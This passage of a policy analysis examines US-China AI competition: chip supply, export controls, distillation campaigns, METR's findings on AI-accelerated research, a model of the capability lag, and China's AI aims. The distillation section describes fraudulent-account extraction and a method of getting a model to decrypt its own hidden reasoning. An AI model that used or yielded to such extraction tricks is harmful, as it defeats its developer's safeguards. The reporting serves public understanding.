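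Epoch calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, even if China expanded memory production 18-fold by then. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, more than Zakaria's figure, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates the flow in two ways. The first takes the chips that prosecutors or journalists say had left legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales that number up for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. Half of the 282,000 came from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers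 in China by the likely sales of each, which gives about 700,000.

Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch allows for between 10 and 80 per cent, and the same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at 10 per cent as at 80. A single new case can also change the estimate, as when the Supermicro charges raised Zakaria's figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Replacing his figure with Epoch's raises China's total from 2.8 million to about 3 million.

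Rented capacity is the largest of the four sources and the hardest to estimate. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had gained access to 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. The company could not legally have imported the chips, but lawyers called the arrangement legal, according to Tom's Hardware. For larger sites, Zakaria had to work from press reports and tender documents, and his biggest unknown was a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

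Chinese companies can probably use rented chips abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data over such a distance, but training needs fast connections between chips in the same building, and a short delay between that building and Beijing does little harm. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their flagship models in South-East Asia. But a company that rents has to share capacity and wait for someone else to build it.

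### How the export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to sell China an AI chip above a set performance level, and BIS can refuse it. Separate controls cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced chipmaking machines. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan, which also make such machines, to restrict their sale. The rules also bar foreign factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

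Each change in the rules since 2022 has led sellers and buyers to adapt.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans chips at or above the level of Nvidia's A100 | Nvidia sells China about 237,000 chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Bans the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 for China |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM | Chinese firms have already stockpiled about 13 million stacks |
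| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Smugglers bring in over $1 billion of chips by July |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Beijing restricts imports of it |
| January 2026 | Allows licences for the H200 | Beijing holds up purchases |

Enforcement has also failed at times. Huawei obtained about $500 million of advanced wafers from TSMC by buying through another company, and in 2025 it was still using the processors TSMC had made.

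The January 2026 rule lets BIS license, case by case, sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the seller must certify that American customers will not face shortages. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow between 787,000 and a million H200s, and that a million would give Chinese laboratories about four times what China could make itself in 2026. But Epoch estimates that a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output. The estimates differ largely over how much China can produce, and Epoch's figure includes hundreds of thousands of chips that depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

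Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, but in August TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described shipments as highly uncertain. Trump and Xi made no progress on chips in November. In late 2026, H200 sales are legal under American licence, but analysts should not count the million permitted chips in China's total until they arrive.

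AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that such rules do not protect the American advantage in total compute, and proposes setting sales by the ratio between the two countries' compute. That ratio would have to include rented chips, which the current rules largely miss because they cover chip sales but not remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close that gap. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-May, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

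Published sources disagree about the law on renting computing power. American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, says export controls have expanded to cover remote cloud services, whereas Epoch wrote in late April that renting abroad was generally permitted, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Epoch's description fits better with the fact that a bill on the subject has passed only one chamber.

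### Tracing "4 per cent" and "11 times"

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, in December 2025. They reflect his "aggressive" scenario, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, far more than public estimates suggested. His median scenario halves those chip numbers and gives Huawei under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Anthropic didn't disclose that it was quoting the scenario most generous to Huawei, and it therefore understated the gap as McGuire sees it.

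Epoch's later figure of just under 4 per cent matches the aggressive scenario partly by coincidence, because Epoch assumes fewer Huawei chips than McGuire did (1.5 million) but also fewer Nvidia chips (5.9 million against 6.75 million). Neither calculation compares the two countries' total computing power, since Google and Amazon also make AI chips, Nvidia sells to many countries, and China also has chips that it imported, smuggled or rented.

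Anthropic also writes that if Washington tightens access to American compute, the United States will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It credits this figure to "one study", without naming it or giving its assumptions, which can change the ratio a great deal. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress, and Epoch's world total was 20 million H100-equivalents when Zakaria wrote. That puts about 15 million in the United States, which is eight times the total inside China but only five times China's total including rented chips.

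Counting only new chips gives much larger ratios. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that America would have an advantage of 21 to 49 times in compute produced in 2026 if China imported and smuggled no chips. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A ratio of eleven is plausible, but until someone identifies the study behind it, an analyst should quote it as Anthropic's claim, not an independent estimate.

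### Horinger and China's electricity

Epoch also studies individual data centres, using satellite images, company statements and a model of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and that its computers draw 170 megawatts. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, puts the site's capacity at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

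Horinger has seven per cent of Colossus 2's compute, which implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's September estimate of Colossus 2's power was 946 megawatts, 5.6 times Horinger's. The American site therefore gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt, because its chips are more efficient. The rest of the 14-fold gap comes from its size. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Horinger is still likely to fall further behind, because the record for the largest site doubled every seven months over the two years to August 2026.

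China could easily power more sites. It added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51, according to *US vs China*, an online data collection that uses official figures from both countries. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce their full output only part of the time, but the difference is still very large. At Horinger's efficiency, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, less than half a per cent of the capacity China added in 2024.

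The same calculation for Nvidia's 2026 output, assuming the efficiency of Colossus 2, gives about 19 gigawatts, more than a third of the American additions. Some of those chips will go abroad and the newest use less power, but electricity could still slow American construction before it slows China's. Spare electricity lets China run inefficient chips in large numbers, but it does not help Huawei finish chips for which it lacks memory.

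### Does more compute make better models?

Anthropic argues that computing power is important to AI progress. Models have improved with compute for more than a decade, and the company's paper attributes most past gains to simply using more of it. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. Some Chinese developers agree that compute is important. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, called chip-manufacturing capacity "the primary bottleneck" at a Beijing event in January 2026, according to The Lowdown Blog's *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026). DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

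Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models and would gain from tighter controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma, held regardless of contrary evidence.

The argument leaves out a good deal, since a rough calculation from compute alone predicts a longer lag than tests have measured. McGuire puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at 4.2-fold a year. If compute alone determined ability, and a country's largest runs were proportional to its total compute, a country with a fifth of the compute would be log 5 / log 4.2 years behind, or about 13 months. A country with an eighth would be about 17 months behind. Yet the best Chinese model trailed by about three months in early December, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by eight on CAISI's stricter test.

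Part of the explanation is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that China can give a few priority projects enough compute to compete. The shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put China's share of world compute at 15 per cent and imagined Beijing putting two thirds of it into one national project. A leading American company would then have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute against the project's 10 per cent, a much smaller advantage than the national totals imply. Chinese developers also save some compute by distilling from American models.

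Better methods also make models more capable. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

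That amount is within China's reach. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take 2.9 million chip-days. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could in theory finish in 36 days. Huawei's chips would take longer in practice, because its software keeps them busy less of the time. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

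Kaplan's statement is hard to reconcile with his company's claim in May that most gains came from more compute, though the two may refer to different periods. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the argument about experiments. If that argument is right, analysts should focus less on the final training run and more on the compute available for research, where the American advantage is large. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's capacity alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the chips inside China. But OpenAI also has to serve its customers with those chips, and no public figures show how much compute it or any Chinese rival has left for research.

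Huawei's chips are better suited to running a finished model than to training one, because running a model often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. TechNode reported in December 2026, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that DeepSeek said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is good evidence that Huawei can serve users of a capable model, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei's chips. The delivery company Meituan does claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of several claims Cunningham tests in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already support large training runs, though they may require a lot of time and many engineers.

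### Do the controls slow China or speed its self-reliance?

Critics say that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) argued that banning even the weakened H20 would cost American firms sales and speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 per cent of the country's market for high-end AI chips, and in May Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, Forkast reported. China is also replacing foreign chipmaking machines, and American Affairs says that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will probably be able to run with half its tools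 made in China.

Much of this evidence concerns market share, which can rise while chips remain scarce. If Nvidia sells nothing, Huawei can take most of the market without making nearly enough chips to meet demand. The evidence on total output and performance supports the case for the controls. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and attributes much of the gap to restrictions on memory and lithography.

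Beijing was also pursuing self-reliance in chips years before the American export controls of October 2022, through its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund. It has since restricted purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Institute for Progress concludes that selling China more chips would add to its computing power without persuading Beijing to build fewer of its own.

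That argument is stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. Orders for two million H200s suggest that many companies would still choose Nvidia if both governments let them, and Huawei would then lose revenue and some of its most demanding customers. Epoch, which thinks the controls are effective, describes how those customers could help Huawei. Laboratories that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them, which makes the chips easier for the next laboratory to use.

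So far the controls have slowed China's production of compute more than they have helped it, and that will probably remain true through 2028. The 2030s are harder to judge, because Huawei is trying to get around the lithography limit by stacking layers of processor circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the machines it needs to bond the layers. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of these machines, drew about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

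## Estimating how long a lead lasts

From compute alone, one would expect an American lead of a year or more, but the leading Chinese models of 2026 mostly trailed by three to eight months. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly with their own ideas and partly by learning from American work. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, Brookings has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how they come so close with far less compute.

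Analysts call the American lead precarious because a laboratory may spend billions to reach a new level of ability, but some of what it learns reaches its competitors within months. It stays ahead only by continuing to make discoveries. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl and RAND's Jim Mitre call the lead "fragile" because China is catching up through both its own innovation and the theft of intellectual property.

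Knowledge passes from the leader to the follower through distillation, through theft, through published research and open-weight models, and through researchers who change employers.

### Distillation

To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that show their reasoning are the most useful, because the new model can also learn how to reach a solution. Distillation passes on skill at the tasks in the prompts, but it does not reveal the original model's design or supply the chips to train a new one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The American complaint is about companies that distil someone else's model through false accounts, in violation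 of the terms of service.

In that statement, published in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a later letter, described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making another 28.8 million through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps to explain why such accounts are hard to spot.

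The US government made the same charge. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. It called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

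OpenAI followed on 30 September with an account of a campaign to extract its models' reasoning, which it normally hides from users. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to decrypt it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence of this.

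Large-scale distillation very probably happened, since several companies and agencies describe the same methods, but how much it helped is far less certain. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington policy group, puts the combined total at 44.8 million exchanges or more, and notes that this is based on Anthropic's own allegations. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 90 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3. Small amounts of good data can matter a great deal late in training, but most of what these models learned came from other sources.

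The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had first released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but their dates would still be wrong. The claim about Fable 5 could be true, but Anthropic released that model only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training.

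### Did Kimi K3.1 Pro improve without distillation?

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Moonshot said that K3's gains came from original architecture. The October column on the Chinese news site ifeng that declared China was back argued that nobody could have distilled K3's new optimiser and attention methods from another company's model. It also noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defences, and treated this as the clearest counter-example to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

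The timing lends the argument some support, because Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 87 days after OpenAI says it stopped the July campaign. But Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the refinement of an already trained model, so K3.1 Pro still had whatever K3 had learned from Claude. Moonshot credits the improvement largely to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and does not require a stronger model to copy.

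K3.1 Pro is therefore good evidence that Moonshot can make progress by itself, but it does not refute the accusation about K3. No one outside Moonshot knows whether all its access to American models had ended, either. Moonshot's next model trained from scratch will be a better test. If it trails American models by much more than K3 did, distillation probably mattered a lot.

K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign that it was distilled from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 did so well on general tests and so badly on software exploits. The same pattern would appear if Moonshot had concentrated on office work and programming. SCSP argues more generally that benchmark scores cannot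 show whether progress was home-grown or distilled.

American companies can narrow this channel by checking identities, watching for unusual patterns of use, hiding their models' reasoning and sharing what they find with one another. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. But Toner (2026), a Georgetown University researcher, told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. ASIS reported that a House committee found Chinese users had kept their access through proxies and resellers after the laboratories tightened their controls.

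Current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal. It also argues that tighter chip controls would help, because distillation still takes a lot of compute.

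### Theft, publication and people

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that its owner's filters would have blocked. The files are portable even for a large model such as K3.1 Pro, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on a single disk drive at one byte each. A stolen model would remove the lag on the day of the theft, but the lag would then begin to grow again because the stolen model would not help much in building the next one. Stolen methods are useful for longer because the thief can train new models with them.

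The amount of American AI technology that China obtains through theft is unknown. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. No American laboratory has publicly reported losing the weights of a frontier model to China. This is only weakly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would steal them without the laboratory noticing. Kahl and Mitre recommend better security at laboratories and data centres, though restricting access to information also slows a laboratory's own researchers.

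Anyone can use the methods in published research and the systems released as open-weight models, so American and Chinese developers learn from each other. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b is on the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled, even though OpenAI published its weights for anyone to use. The ifeng column reports that a founder of Cursor, an American coding company, called Moonshot's K2.5 the strongest base model in the company's evaluations. Anthropic sees Chinese laboratories moving away from open source and keeping their best models private. If that continues, American developers will learn less from them.

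American AI labs already keep many of their best methods secret. When the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's research this autumn, the company removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers" from the published report. This secrecy slows competitors in the United States as well as in China, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims.

Researchers carry knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a very large training run stable. Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent is a prominent example, but counting such moves would not tell analysts how much useful knowledge each person took. A confidentiality agreement can stop researchers from taking files but not from remembering which experiments failed. The American government could protect more of this knowledge by making it attractive for researchers to stay.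 Visa restrictions meant to protect secrets could send researchers to Chinese laboratories, which Anthropic says already have world-class talent.

### When AI speeds up AI research

All these channels shorten the lag. AI that helps build better AI could lengthen it if the leader's models speed up its researchers more than the follower's models speed up theirs.

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

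| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 per cent |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of training without human help. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

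If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast, for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments, and experiments require chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12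 times.

METR did not study any Chinese laboratory, so its assessment cannot show whether the American lead is growing. That depends on how much faster each side has become, and Chinese developers also use AI in their research. According to the September advisory, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its software. An American model that speeds up American research can also speed up Chinese research if Chinese companies can get access to it.

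American laboratories also have more compute for running AI systems that do research and for testing their ideas, and Anthropic expects this to produce a lead in methods. Public results do not show such a lead so far. Between October 2025 and December 2026, while Anthropic was speeding up, the best Chinese model's lag fell from about seven months, the long-run average, to about three.

This may be partly because the acceleration is still inside the laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

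### A simple model of the lag

A small calculation helps show how these forces combine. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of the quantities.

Suppose the leader's ability grows at speed v. The follower's grows at its own speed u, plus whatever it gains by copying, and copying closes a fraction k of the gap each month. The gap then changes each month by

v − u − k × gap.

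The follower has more to copy as the gap grows, so a small gap widens and a large one narrows until it settles at (v − u)/k. Dividing that gap by the leader's speed gives the lag in months.

One unit of ability is what the leader gains in a month at its starting speed, so v = 1. If the follower advances at half that speed without copying (u = 0.5), and copying closes 7 per cent of the gap each month (k = 0.07), the lag settles at about seven months, close to Epoch AI's long-run average.

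| Case | v | u | k | Gap in ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 14.3 | 7.1 |
| Only the leader twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| Follower's own speed halved | 1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Copying halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Own speed and copying both halved | 1 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

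If both sides double their speed, the lag in months stays the same but the gap in what their models can do doubles. A government that tracks only the lag would miss this change. Doubling only the leader's speed lengthens the lag by just half, because a faster leader also gives its rival more to copy.

The history since 2023 fits the model only in part. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress at the frontier became almost twice as fast in April 2024, and the Chinese lag has still averaged about seven months. But the gap in ability shrank instead of doubling, from about 26 points in September 2023 to about nine in November 2025, by SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart. Chinese developers had started late, and in 2023 they were probably still closing an unusually large gap.

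### Could policy secure a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Washington might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping distillation and closing off access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. It gave no calculation for the range. In the model, restricting distillation lowers k and restricting chip access mainly lowers u.

Copying would have to fall by 40 per cent for a seven-month lag to lengthen and settle at 12 months, and by 70 per cent for it to settle at 24. Distillation is only one form of copying, so ending it would be enough for a 12-month lag only if it made up at least two fifths of all copying, and nobody knows whether it does. Chip controls alone could not produce a 24-month lead, because copying at 7 per cent a month would hold the lag to about 14 months even if the follower made no progress of its own (u = 0).

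Halving both copying and the follower's own speed would eventually bring the lag to 21 months, well inside Anthropic's range. With copying at half its old rate, the lag would take about 20 months to move halfway to its new level. If both cuts took effect at the end of 2026, the lag would be about 15 months at the end of 2028, compared with about 11 months if only copying were halved.

These results also depend on a starting lag of seven months. By December 2026 the best Chinese model was only about three months behind. If three months is the new settled lag and the follower's own speed is still 0.5, copying must be closing about 17 per cent of the gap each month. Halving both copying and the follower's own speed would then lengthen the lag to nine months, which is below Anthropic's range.

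A 12-month lead is therefore possible if the United States acts on both channels at once and most of the measures work. A 24-month lead would require closing both channels almost completely, which looks unachievable by 2028. "Lock in" is also too strong, because if Washington later relaxed its controls and k returned to 0.07, half of the extra lead would disappear in about 10 months.

### Where the model breaks down

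The model assumes that copying always closes the same fraction of the gap, but copying may become harder near the frontier. Laboratories guard their latest abilities most closely, and some, such as advanced hacking, never appear in the answers ordinary customers receive. If copying does become harder, the follower would catch up quickly at first and then get stuck some way behind.

A shortage of chips or engineers may also limit how fast the follower can copy. Once the follower reaches that limit, a larger gap does not lead to more copying. If copying can never add more than 0.3 units a month, for example, the follower advances by at most 0.8 units a month against the leader's 1, and the lag keeps growing by at least 2.4 months a year.

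A threshold in AI research would be a bigger problem for the model. If AI could do all of AI research, progress might suddenly become many times faster. If the leader reached that point three months before the follower and then advanced ten times as fast, it would make 30 months' worth of progress at the old speed before the follower got there. The lag would still be three months, but analysts could not have predicted from the average lag in earlier years that three months would come to represent so much progress.

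Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but AI research might still run short of chips for experiments or of easy discoveries. Cotra thinks that extending the current acceleration, an extrapolation she calls naive, would bring superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

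Theft could undo such a lead just as suddenly. The model treats copying as steady, but stolen weights would arrive all at once. A follower that stole the leader's weights just after the leader crossed the threshold would have the same automated researchers within days, though fewer chips to run them on.

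## Judging what Beijing is trying to achieve

Analysts have to infer Beijing's intent from what Chinese leaders write, what China spends, what company founders say and how all of them behave. They can't learn it from China's capabilities, and no benchmark measures it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | The priorities that officials and companies have to follow | The wording is vague, and leaders do not publish secret programmes |
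| Budgets and investment | How much money goes to which purpose | Low spending may reflect a shortage of chips or capital, not of ambition |
| Founders' statements | What a company hopes to build | Founders also want to impress investors and officials, and they do not set state policy |
| Behaviour | What leaders will give up to reach an aim | The same action can serve several aims |

Evidence helps an analyst judge Beijing's aims only if it is more likely under some aims than others. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has a serious programme to reach AGI first, then reads a new national plan that does not mention AGI. If a government without such a programme would publish a plan like that 90 per cent of the time, and one with a quiet programme would do so 60 per cent of the time, the analyst's estimate should fall only to about 22 per cent. Suppose instead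 that Beijing moves most of the country's best chips to a single laboratory. If this would happen 50 per cent of the time with such a programme and 5 per cent of the time without one, the estimate should rise from 30 per cent to about 81. These percentages are invented, but they show why an analyst should give more weight to where the chips go than to what the plans leave out.

### The AI+ initiative

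China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. The document covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Science comes first on the list, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the most urgent priorities as boosting the economy and coping with demographic change. AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the document.

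The State Council's best-known AI target is for take-up of AI agents, smart devices and similar products to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the target too broadly, as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. China might get much of the way to the State Council's target by selling people new phones, without much change in how its factories work.

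The domestic reasons for the policy are clear. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and its over-60 population is nearly as large as the entire US population. Robots could replace some of the missing workers. But automation could also worsen youth unemployment, which VandeHei puts at about 19 per cent, so the leadership has reasons to steer adoption as well as speed it up.

Even so, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls AI "far and away" the technology that China's leaders care about most, in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026). He thinks they see it as a way to improve a huge number of industries, while Americans fit every development into a story about AGI.

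The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. It mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. It says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a phrase Transformer reads as cautious and uncommitted. The plan is more definite about embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to the House committee on China in April, called embodied AI a major priority of the plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund (Chan 2026).

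### Opposite readings of the same documents

Analysts can read the same official document differently, as they do with China's 2017 AI plan. Chan, in the newsletter High Capacity, finds one passing reference to AGI in it, in a phrase about mathematical models and theories. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats the plan as the start of a clear line of policy leading to AI+. It argues that state institutions, elite laboratories and companies are mobilising together, and that Beijing wants AGI as a source of international power as well as a tool of modernisation.

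Translation adds to the difficulty. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a versatile tool more than a machine that rivals people. A count of references to "AGI" in Chinese policy therefore depends partly on the translator. Counting words is a weak method anyway, because a ministry can repeat a fashionable term without spending any money on the technology.

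CNAS dealt with the ambiguity by interpreting developments in China through four lenses, and found a mix of all four. It also acknowledges that AGI, though a rising priority for Beijing, might never become the guiding goal of China's AI community.

A mixed answer is plausible because "China" includes people with different aims. Many officials see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which American Affairs describes as perhaps the most influential view in practice. Several leading scientists do want AGI but doubt that ever larger language models will produce it. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that real general intelligence needs a body and experience of the physical world. *China's Embodied AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that China backs embodied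 AI for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI.

American analysts who look only for giant training runs could miss a Chinese effort to reach AGI through robotics. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks each country imagines AGI in terms of what it already has, chips in America and manufacturing in China, and so may not recognise what the other is building.

### Is the race an American construction?

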